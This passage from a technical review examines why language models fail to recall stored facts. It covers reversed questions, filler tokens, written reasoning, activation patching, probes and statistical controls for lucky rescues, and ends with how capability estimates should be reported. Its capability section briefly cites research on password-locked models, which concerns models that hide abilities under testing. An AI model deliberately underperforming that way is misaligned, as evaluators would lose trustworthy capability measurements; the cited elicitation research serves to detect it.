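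Even the 9-point gap in the open questions is hard to interpret, because WikiProfile defines direction by a single article. Another text may well have introduced Paterson first and then named his band. GPT-5 answered 74% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost zero for Berglund and colleagues' invented facts, which suggests that its training text often covered both orders. Some reverse questions also contain extra details to make the answer unique. For example, a question asking which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival also has to name the director, and the model may then recall the film from the director.

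Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. But a model that thinks can also work forwards, by listing Scottish bands of the 1980s and recalling the bassist of each. So the improvement, like the multiple-choice results, is compatible with facts being stored in only one direction.

An experiment with invented facts could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train a model on some pairs of bands and bassists in one order only and on others in both orders. They would confirm that it recognised the right bands in multiple-choice questions, then edit only the forward link, so that each band led to a different bassist. If the model then matched the band with the new bassist, it had been checking forwards, whereas if it still chose the original, it had a separate reverse link. The pairs learned in both orders would serve as a control. If the edit left their reverse links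 intact, the model should still be able to name those bands without being given options.

### A missing link rather than a late result

A model that can describe Uriah Hawthorne when given his name, but can't name him when given *Abyssal Melodies*, has stored the fact and fails to access it. For facts learned in one order only, this seems to happen because the parameters contain no usable link from the work to the composer, which we could equally describe as missing knowledge of the reverse link. The strongest evidence is that the right name is no more probable than a random one, and that models learn the reverse link only when something in training encourages it.

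If no layer gets from *Abyssal Melodies* to Hawthorne, the failure is not one of timing, because there is no late result to move to an earlier layer. Output probabilities can't completely rule out a trace of his name in the hidden states, so back-patching is worth trying. It should fail for facts learned in only one order, even if it sometimes fixes reversed questions about facts learned in both orders.

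Running more layers doesn't seem to remove the difficulty either, even when the facts are in the prompt. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes training a model with added loops to follow a chain of entries in a table. The model learned this almost perfectly when each step went from the left side of a line to the right. It stopped making progress when it had to find an entry on the right and report the one on the left, although the number of steps was no obstacle in the other direction. The study makes no claim about facts stored in parameters, but it shows that extra depth alone may not be enough to make a lookup work backwards.

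For real facts, the failures probably have more than one cause. GPT-5 failed to recall 26% of encoded facts in reverse. It may have read some of these in only one order. For others, it may have a reverse link that is too weak or that a competing answer overrides. Timing could matter for this second group, but WikiProfile can't show how large the group is.

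## Filler tokens and written reasoning before the answer

Some of the failures described so far become rarer when there are extra tokens between the question and the answer. These tokens can be filler, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, or reasoning that the model writes. Both give the model more positions to compute in, but only written reasoning carries a finished result back to the first layer.

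### More positions or more steps

In a toy model with three layers, each layer at each position can either look up one fact or add two numbers from the layer below. The model starts computing once it has read the whole question, "Tungsten, carbon, oxygen, neon: total atomic number?" Answering takes four lookups and three additions. The answer position alone can do only three of these seven steps, one per layer. With three filler tokens before the answer position, the model can complete all seven.

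| Layer | Filler 1 | Filler 2 | Filler 3 | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tungsten: 74 | Carbon: 6 | Oxygen: 8 | Neon: 10 |
| 2 | | 74 + 6 = 80 | | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| 3 | | | | 80 + 18 = 98 |

A second question asks for the currency of the country where the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born. It takes only four lookups (Lennon, Ono, Japan, yen), but each needs the result of the one before. After three layers the model has reached Japan and has no layer left for the last lookup. A hundred filler tokens would only add a hundred positions that also stop at Japan. But if the model writes the word "Japan", that word enters the first layer at the next position, and the model can look up the yen.

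Written reasoning therefore lengthens the chain of dependent steps. In a model with L layers, n filler tokens add n × L hidden states, but the longest chain is still L steps. This limit is the same whether a tester inserts the dots or the model writes them, because a dot that was certain to appear carries no intermediate result.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes the same limit in terms of complexity theory. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed-depth circuit can solve if its width can grow with the input. Filler makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so the model stays in TC⁰. A long enough chain of written reasoning can let it solve problems outside TC⁰, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. Filler probably still helps with some problems in TC⁰, especially those that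 require checking many combinations at once.

### Models that had to learn to use filler

Two studies from 2023 found that filler tokens did not help commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and mathematics tests. Pfau and colleagues tested whether transformers could use filler at all by training a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a task that suits parallel computation. The model is given a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and must determine whether any three entries add up to a multiple of ten in each digit position, as 10, 73 and 27 do. On lists of 12 entries, the model scored 66% without filler, which is close to guessing, and 100% with it.

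The model learned this only because half of its training examples included the sums of all the pairs, which can be computed in parallel across filler positions. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on filler alone, it scored about 71% on lists of 14, the same as without filler. Training on reasoning whose later steps depended on earlier ones failed in eight of nine runs. Much human reasoning has that form, so Pfau and colleagues thought current language models were unlikely to benefit from filler. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains models to use fixed blocks of filler tokens as a workspace for reasoning.

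### Competition mathematics without written reasoning

By late 2025, some large models were using filler without any such training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two-thirds of them from an American middle-school contest. The prompt gave ten solved examples and told the model to reply with only a number. It then gave the problem alone, the problem followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, or five copies of the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

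| Model | Problem once | With filler to 300 | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

For Opus 4.5, chance would produce a gain this large less than once in a million trials. Filler significantly helped 8 of 17 models at the 5% level, and repetition helped 14 of 21. The earliest model to benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so the ability existed for well over a year before this test detected it. Weaker models gained more reliably from repetition than from filler, perhaps because a second copy of the problem gives them something meaningful to process, as repeated prompts do in other subjects.

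The gain grew smoothly with the amount of filler and then levelled off. Opus 4.5 scored 49.0% with a count to 30, 50.5% with a count to 100, 51.5% with a count to 1,000, and 50.2% with a count to 3,000. Opus 4's gain peaked at 300 and had fallen by about half at 3,000.

The gain came from the filler tokens themselves, not from the instructions, which told the model that filler would give it extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by varying the prompt. Accuracy was 45.8% when the model was promised filler but received none, almost the same as the baseline without filler. It was 50.4% when the filler came without an explanation and 51.1% when it was described as a distraction. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers.

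On a second set of problems, generated strings of five to seven arithmetic operations, counting to 100 as filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. The competition problems also involve a lot of calculation, so filler may help only with arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as filler lowered its accuracy on the generated problems from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

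With 12,000 tokens available for reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so filler tokens closed only about an eighth of the gap between answering directly and reasoning in writing first. This is roughly what we would expect if most of these problems need several sequential steps, though written reasoning also lets the model check its work.

### What happens at the filler positions

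Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar gains in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and could also examine their hidden states. Some of their questions require facts from the model's parameters, such as one that asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93. On such questions, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. When the model had to add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%, but Kimi's rose from 27% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because the causal mask prevents those tokens from attending to the question.

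On questions with two facts, the logit lens showed the first number most clearly at the first few filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not, so these errors were failures to combine two facts the model had already retrieved.

Patching confirmed that the model uses the information it stores at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the stored attention data for the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

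They also compared filler with written reasoning on chains of equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as in an ordinary forward pass, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is what the toy model would do, but the comparison covers only one task and relies on averaged plots.

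Not every gain from filler has this explanation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on generated arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic, which closely matches Greenblatt's result. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, GLM-5 had no significant gain on either, and GPT-5.5 was already above 98% on both without filler.

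The effect also depended on the type of filler. For Qwen3 235B, the types that helped most when the prompt contained solved examples were among the most harmful when it contained none. In one multiplication test without examples, filler still helped when Baherwani and colleagues stopped it from attending to anything before it. Those positions could not have processed the question, but they may have helped by changing how the answer position distributed its attention. A gain from filler is therefore not enough to show that a model used the extra positions to compute. The patching results are better evidence.

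### How often thinking recovers a fact

WikiProfile gives the fullest comparison of direct answering and thinking for single facts. Calderon and colleagues took the facts each model failed to recall when answering directly and counted how many it recalled after thinking. For models trained to think, they report that thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts. For unencoded facts, they give 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The shares of facts in each profile imply 4–19%, so 5–20% fits better. The table shows the rates calculated from those shares.

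| Model | Encoded facts recovered | Unencoded facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 2% |

For the strongest models, the last column is based on few cases. Of the facts Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall directly, it had failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of those. Gemma, in the last row, wasn't specially trained to think and reasoned only because it was prompted to, which may be why it recovered so little. It is also much smaller than most of the other models.

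Calderon and colleagues observe that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. But there was more room to improve on rare facts, since the model failed to directly recall 37% of those it had encoded, compared with 15% of the popular ones. Thinking recovered a smaller share of the missed rare facts (about 55%) than of the missed popular ones (about 73%).

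Reasoning models may not reason in the best way for recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that these models recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Further training with rewards for correct answers also improved their recall.

### Extra computation and related facts

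It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question like "Who is the author of this book?", which has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared three models with thinking switched on and off, using 1,000 difficult factual questions from a set called SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 template questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p, and the answers are independent,

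pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The advantage of thinking persisted, and often widened, as the number of attempts (k) grew. For Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If thinking only made unlikely answers somewhat more likely, its advantage should have shrunk with more attempts, because even an answer with a probability of 1% turns up at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time. Thinking did not help more with questions labelled as needing several steps, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

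Gekhman and colleagues then looked for the cause using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length as the original, and had the model answer. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with repetition up to about 2,000 tokens, but was smaller at about 4,000 and kept falling after that.

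They call this a computational buffer and suggest that it lets the model get past the depth limit of a single forward pass. Repeated text that the experimenters supply can't do that because, like any filler, it only adds positions. So the model did not need to send a late result back to an early layer to answer the questions that this repetition fixed.

Ordinary thinking reached 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same questions, not much more than the meaningless text, but in pass@k the meaningless text fell well short of ordinary thinking. To find out what the content adds, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning and removed any that restated the question or linked an answer to it. They then switched thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, while meaningless text of the same length recovered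 much less. They call the effect factual priming, after the way one idea helps people recall related ones.

Without thinking first, Gemini named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It still answered correctly when the statement about the tenth king was removed from the list, but with filler of the same length it named the seventh king. Nine kings in order are a strong hint, though the model produced them itself.

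A list extracted this way may also contain clues to the answer. If the model had already found the answer, its later reasoning could include facts about that person or place that don't mention the question. A stricter filter that removed every fact naming the answer weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Facts that point to the answer without naming it can still pass such a filter.

When the model recalls facts wrongly, its answers are more often wrong too. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash itself check each extracted fact, this time with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one error. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, which explains much of this difference, but a smaller difference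 remained between answers to the same question. The false facts may have misled the model, or the wrong facts and wrong answers may have had a common cause.

### Whether the fact was there before the model thought

A correct answer that appears only after thinking doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact all along, because thinking might just make its answers more varied. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times when answering directly might give several different answers in eight attempts after thinking, two of them correct. Its average accuracy would rise even though its access to the fact hadn't improved. Higher average accuracy therefore doesn't rule out this explanation, and neither does higher pass@k, which more varied answers tend to raise.

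To test whether thinking helps mainly by making guesses more varied, Calderon and colleagues measured how consistently models answered each question correctly. More variety should raise the number of questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts, but not the number with seven or eight. Both numbers rose in nearly all the models trained to think, which excludes variety as the main cause. In the Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, consistency fell, as expected if thinking mostly made their guesses more varied. *Thinking to Recall* provides weaker evidence against this explanation, though its template questions have so many possible answers that lucky guesses should be rare.

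A model might also infer the answer from other facts, and neither study rules this out. To say where Oasis played their first show, it could recall that the band came from Manchester and that a club called the Boardwalk put on new bands there. Calderon and colleagues think inference is unlikely to explain most of the gains, because their questions need no deduction and thinking recovered far fewer unencoded facts than encoded ones. But they acknowledge that a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

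WikiProfile helps show how strongly a right answer after thinking suggests that the model had stored the fact, because its passage questions test storage separately and without thinking. GPT-5 had stored 88% of the facts it could not recall directly, and 96% of those it recovered by thinking. For GPT-5 mini, the share rose from 70% to 86%, so about one in seven recovered facts had failed the storage test. The test may have missed some facts that were stored, but on a subject where a model has stored little, a right answer after thinking would be even weaker evidence of storage.

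When Gemini lists nine kings and then names the tenth, it supplies its own hints. Every name comes from its parameters, so the list is no evidence against the fact having been stored, but it does weaken the case for a timing failure because it changes the information the model works from as well as the order of its steps. Repeating "Let me think." adds no facts, but it gives the model hundreds of extra token positions. An experimenter would need a control something like the frozen version of back-patching to tell whether the extra positions or better timing helped.

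## Tests that separate missing knowledge from failed access

The repairs described so far can also serve as tests for diagnosing a single wrong answer. The first tests show whether the model has stored the facts, and the later ones are for finding out why it failed to use them.

### A procedure for one wrong answer

The tester first asks for each fact on its own. If the model usually gets them all right, its wrong answer to the combined question is an access failure. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) applies this test to weekday arithmetic. The small model SmolLM3 was right 96% of the time when counting forward once from a given day, but only 36% of the time when counting forward twice. If it had combined the two steps without adding errors, it would have scored about 92% (0.96²), so most of the errors came from combining them.

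If the model fails on a single fact, the tester asks for the fact again within a passage like the one where the model probably read it, as WikiProfile's encoding test does. The tester then changes the order of the prompt, repeats it, adds filler and allows thinking. If the model's weights are open, the tester can also patch its hidden states and train probes on them.

These steps can change which words each position can attend to (visibility), how many positions can be processed at once (parallel computation), or how long a chain of dependent steps can be (serial depth). Some also supply information missing from the original question.

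| Step | What changes | If the answer is now right | If it is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each fact alone | Only one lookup is needed; the second question names the bridge entity | The model has stored the facts | Try a source-like passage |
| Use a source-like passage | Information: related text without the answer | The fact is stored, unless the passage lets the model infer it | The fact may be missing |
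| Change the order | Visibility | Order matters, through timing or a position bias | This order was not the only obstacle |
| Repeat the prompt | Visibility and parallel computation | The first copy came too early, or the model needed more room | The model may need more serial depth |
| Add filler | Parallel computation | More positions helped, or the filler shifted attention | The model may need more serial depth, or may be unable to use filler |
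| Allow thinking | Parallel computation, serial depth and related facts that the model recalls | Probably an access failure of unknown cause | More evidence that the fact is missing, but not proof |
| Back-patch | When a result becomes available, and serial depth | A timing failure, if the controls fail | No usable late result, or the wrong layers |
| Train a probe | Nothing in the model | The information is readable | The information is absent, or the probe can't read it |

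Each step needs several attempts, because a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored. Xia and colleagues calculated that a word with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample will be missing from 10 samples in a row 35% of the time, and from 20 in a row 12% of the time. Even after 20 failures, the chance of success per sample could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

### Lucky rescues

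The main error in using this procedure is to count any rescue as proof of knowledge. If a model lacks a fact but guesses it with probability p in each of m independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.02 and m = 50, this is 64%. Five versions of the prompt with ten samples each give 50 attempts.

Pass@k has the same weakness, because it also counts a single success. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. One lucky answer in 50 samples therefore gives a pass@10 of 20% and a pass@50 of 100%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimate assumes independent samples. Attempts at the same question are rarely independent, so extra attempts usually produce a lucky success somewhat less often than the formula suggests.

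Requiring more correct answers helps rule out lucky guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing at random among five options has only about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten. But real guesses are not random, and a model that names Paris whenever it doesn't know a host city will be right every time if the answer is Paris.

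Patching can involve far more than 50 attempts. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states, one at a time, from a model's written reasoning about a school mathematics problem into a run where they asked for only the answer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with written reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the right answer.

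About 180 reasoning tokens and half of the 32 layers give nearly 3,000 patching attempts per problem. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still worked. If a problem has ten successful patches and each has an independent 20.7% chance of still working after the replacement, at least one will work 90% of the time. The average problem had hundreds of successful patches, so random vectors might also have rescued most problems under the "at least one" rule.

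A random vector may work partly because it disrupts the instruction to answer without steps, as many of the patched runs wrote out their reasoning anyway. The share of patches that succeed is more informative than whether any patch succeeds. When a problem that the written reasoning had solved was compared with one it had not, the solved problem had the higher share in 82% of comparisons.

A search can also introduce the answer through the way it selects states. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) sorted the states from each question's reasoning by whether patching them gave the right answer. They then turned the last state of the direct prompt towards the average of the successful states and away from the average of the others. Llama's mean accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary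 written reasoning.

On a yes/no question whose answer is yes, however, the "successful" states are those that make the model say yes. Turning the state towards the unsuccessful average lowered accuracy to 9%, far below what guessing would achieve on the many yes/no tasks, which suggests that these directions partly encode the answer. The method also worked on arithmetic problems with open answers, but there the states came from reasoning that had often already reached the solution. Accuracy stayed at 46% when the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, and a predictor given only the direct prompt did not improve it either. The 85% is therefore the accuracy of a search that uses the answer key, and it overstates what the model could do without one.

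### Controls for each kind of rescue

When a step turns a model's wrong answer into a right one, the tester needs two controls. To check whether the step helped at all, the tester compares it with a plain retry that uses the same number of samples. To check whether the model had the knowledge, the tester applies the same step to facts the model cannot have learned, where any right answers must come from guessing or inference.

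Events after the end of the training data make good control facts, provided the model has no search tool. They should resemble the real questions in answer type and in how easy they are to guess. Invented answers can be too hard to guess. The models that Xia and colleagues tested never produced an invented English word from its first letter, but they produced a real word that almost fits the definition for 14–21% of the items. A tester who used only invented words would conclude that the first-letter hint never causes lucky answers.

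Tests that use hints need a version with a misleading hint, such as the wrong first letter, and multiple-choice tests need a version without the right answer. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with the wrong word that best fitted the definition, the models chose the replacement in 28–41% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. When the right word was available, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the replacement. They therefore recognised many of the words, but some of their success came from picking the option that fitted best.

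Small noise like that of Lepori and colleagues is too weak a control for patching. A random vector of the same length as the real state is better. The state of an unrelated word from the same layer is better still, because it also resembles the states the model normally produces.

The tester should also choose the layer pair in advance. Serval screened 78 pairs for back-patching on two-fact prompts, then retested the best two on new prompts against a control state. The result was unstable, so a gain found during such a search may disappear in a retest.

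### Correcting the share of access failures

With a set of errors and a set of control items, a tester can estimate how many of the errors are access failures. Let A be this share. Suppose that a step rescues a share s of the access failures, and a share f of the errors where the knowledge is missing. The share of all errors that it rescues is then

r = A·s + (1 − A)·f

The tester can measure r on the real errors and f on the control items, but usually doesn't know s. Since s can't exceed 1, r is at most A + (1 − A)·f, and solving for A gives

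A ≥ (r − f) / (1 − f)

If a step corrects 40% of the errors and 10% of the control items, then at least one third of the errors are access failures, because (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 1/3.

The result is a lower bound because no step repairs every access failure. If the step repaired only 60% of them, the same measurements would give A = (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 60%.

The shares that Calderon and colleagues report for GPT-5 on WikiProfile imply that thinking rescued 58% of the facts the model could not recall directly. With the unencoded facts as control items (f = 17%), the formula gives a lower bound of about 50%. This is well below the 88% that the storage test found, because thinking repaired only some of the access failures.

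The correction resembles an older one for guessing in multiple-choice tests. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses the same simplifying assumption, that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. With four options and 55% accuracy, the model would know (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 40%, of the answers. Lucky guesses would account for the other 15 percentage points, more than a quarter of its correct answers.

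The lower bound depends on three assumptions:

- The model lacks the facts in the control items. If it has stored some of them, f is too high and the bound is lower than it needs to be, which is a safe error.
- Lucky rescues are as common among the control items as among real errors with missing knowledge. If the real rate is 25% instead of 10%, the example gives only 20% access failures instead of a third.
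- The tester treats both sets in the same way. The model must have answered the control items wrongly at first too, and the number of attempts and the scoring must be the same.

The one third in the example is also subject to sampling error. With 100 errors and 100 control items, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 22% to 45%.

The formula applies to a set of questions, so it can't classify any single answer. It also can't show whether timing caused an access failure, since a step may repair the failure for other reasons.

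### A worked example

In this invented example, a 32-layer model with open weights has to name the city where the architect of the Varnholt Library was born. The architect, Ada Brenning, was born in Linz, but in 20 direct answers the model never names Linz and usually says Vienna.

The tester first asks for each fact separately. The model names Ada Brenning as the architect in all eight attempts and Linz as her birthplace in seven. It has therefore stored both facts, and the original error is an access failure. The tester doesn't need to use a source-like passage.

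The next steps look for the cause.

| Test | Answers of "Linz" |
|---|---|
| Plain retry | 1 of 20 |
| Library named before the question about the birthplace | 0 of 20 |
| Prompt repeated | 1 of 20 |
| Filler added | 2 of 20 |
| Thinking | 19 of 20 |

Neither the new order nor the repetition helps, and two successes with filler are too few to distinguish its effect from that of the retry. The model answers correctly when it thinks first, and it writes Brenning's name before the answer, but thinking could fix either a timing failure or a format failure.

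The tester then reads the hidden states at the end of "Varnholt Library" with Patchscopes. In similar questions that the model answers correctly, the architect's name usually becomes readable around layer 10, but here it appears only at layer 17. The tester has already found from 200 other failed questions that back-patching from layer 18 to layer 6 works best, so they try only that pair.

| Change at "Varnholt Library" | Answer |
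|---|---|
| Back-patching from layer 18 to layer 6 | Linz |
| The same, with the copied state frozen up to layer 18 | Linz |
| Layer 18 state from a question about another building | Graz, where that building's architect was born |
| Random vector of the same length | Vienna |
| State converted to Brenning's input form, but left at layer 18 | Vienna |

The random vector doesn't repair the answer, so disturbing the state is not enough. The other building's state produces the birthplace of that building's architect, so the copied state determines whose birthplace the model looks up. Converting the state without moving it doesn't help, so format alone can't explain the failure. The same layer pair produces the right answer on three of 100 control questions whose second fact is too recent for the model to have learned, so a lucky repair is possible but unlikely.

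The model has almost certainly stored both facts, so its wrong answer was an access failure. The cause was probably timing, because the model identified the architect late and answered correctly when the same result arrived earlier. The timing explanation is the least certain of these conclusions, since an earlier result also leaves more layers for the rest of the computation.

If the random vector had also produced Linz, the tester could not have concluded that timing caused the failure. If the model had failed to give Brenning's birthplace when asked for it alone, when given the opening of her biography, and when allowed to think first, the tester would have provisionally concluded that it lacked the fact.

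### When probes and behaviour disagree

A model sometimes fails every behavioural test even though a probe can decode the right answer from its hidden states. The model may have knowledge it can't use, but the probe may instead have learned the task itself or used information correlated with the answer.

A common check is to train a second probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy may come mostly from memorising. The gap was much larger in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where probes for parity, a yes/no property of a sequence, were almost 100% accurate, while control probes of the same size, trained on shuffled labels, stayed at 50%.

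Even high selectivity doesn't show that the model learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that could partly predict whether film reviews were positive from the states of an untrained copy of BERT, a language model, with random weights. Shuffled labels might not reveal this problem, because a random network's states still contain information about which words a review uses, and those words predict its tone. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised version of the network.

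The right controls for a probe depend on the shortcuts available to it. Random-label tasks guard against probes that memorise a label for each word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues that these tasks don't suit its letter-counting experiment because a probe could not count letters by memorising labels.

Probes may also detect how hard a question is instead of what the model knows. Xia and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would fail to name a word. The probes did better than chance, but the average failure rate of five other models on the same word predicted failure better than any probe did. Neither the probes nor other signals could reliably separate words that a model recognised from words it did not.

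Even if a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information the probe detects. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a test that removes the information from the hidden states and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that removing a single direction is not enough to test whether the model needs the information.

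The opposite disagreement is easier to resolve. If a probe can't find a fact but the model reliably produces it without being given the answer, the fact is stored. The probe may have looked at the wrong layer or position, or it may be too simple to decode the format in which the fact is stored.

### Models available only through an API

An API lets a tester send prompts to a model and receive its answers, usually without access to the hidden states. Without that access, the tester can still do every step except patching and probing. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of testing a frontier model on all of WikiProfile at about $500, and using fewer samples or leaving out the multiple-choice questions would make it much cheaper.

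Some APIs also return probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Sok and colleagues found that uncertainty about the first token of an answer helped predict errors in all 16 of their models. Supplying the right first token corrected about two-thirds of errors when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but less than a third when it had ranked it below 1,000th. An error is therefore a better candidate for an access failure when the right first token ranked near the top, although a high rank could also reflect a plausible guess.

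Asking a model how sure it is doesn't replace these measurements. Xia and colleagues had models rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recognising a word, and the ratings predicted no better than chance whether the models could name it.

A tester who can't access the model's hidden states can still narrow down the cause by comparing which fixes work. If repeating the prompt helps but filler of the same length doesn't, extra positions alone are not enough, and the model probably needs the words in the second copy. If filler helps as much as repetition, the likely explanation is more parallel computation. If only thinking helps, the cause is still unclear. Hidden reasoning can invalidate all these comparisons, so the tester has to switch it off or check that the model isn't using it.

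These comparisons can show that a model failed to access knowledge it has, and sometimes that the failure depends on the order of the prompt. They can't show which layer finished too late. To find that out, the tester would have to repeat the experiment on an open model that makes the same error, and the closed model might still fail for a different reason.

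## What a capability estimate should report

Tests may show that a model has stored both facts needed to answer a question, even though it still answers wrongly. Whether the model is capable of answering the question depends on what "capable" means. People use the word differently, and the choice of meaning can change the result of a safety assessment.

### What a system does and what it could do

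On one view, a capability is what a system does in use. Someone who asks where a library's architect was born and gets the wrong city gains nothing from the facts stored in the model's parameters. A tester can measure capability in this sense directly by asking questions the way users do and counting the right answers. But the result can change while the model stays the same, for example when users learn to ask for step-by-step reasoning.

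On the other view, a capability is what a system could do with modest help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) has a term for each view. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses to a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it does so with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, the prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

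By this standard, a tester may ask the model to think before it names the architect's birthplace, because the request adds no facts. But telling the model who the architect was would give it half of what it has to find. WikiProfile's passages are harder to classify, since they add related text but not the answer. As with stored facts, repeated failure can't prove that a capability is missing.

### Competence and performance

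The two views resemble the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, a speaker's competence is an idealised knowledge of the grammar, and performance is the constrained way in which that knowledge appears in actual speech. Cognitive scientists use the same terms for other abilities. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of two students, one who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. It observes that language model researchers almost always worry that a right answer hides a lack of competence, as with the first student, and seldom ask whether a wrong answer hides competence, as with the second.

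A false-belief test checks whether the subject can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model trained only to continue text may be unable to reply in the format the test requires, yet still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different continuations. Comparisons with people can also be unfair when people get instructions and practice trials and models get neither.

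Researchers dispute whether the distinction between competence and performance suits language models. One objection is that it treats them too much like people. Another is that researchers don't agree on where a model's competence would be found. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) looks for it in the probabilities a model gives to strings of text, and treats the model's replies to prompts as performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) looks for it in the model's hidden states, and places output probabilities between performance and competence. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) found no generally accepted framework for studying competence in these models.

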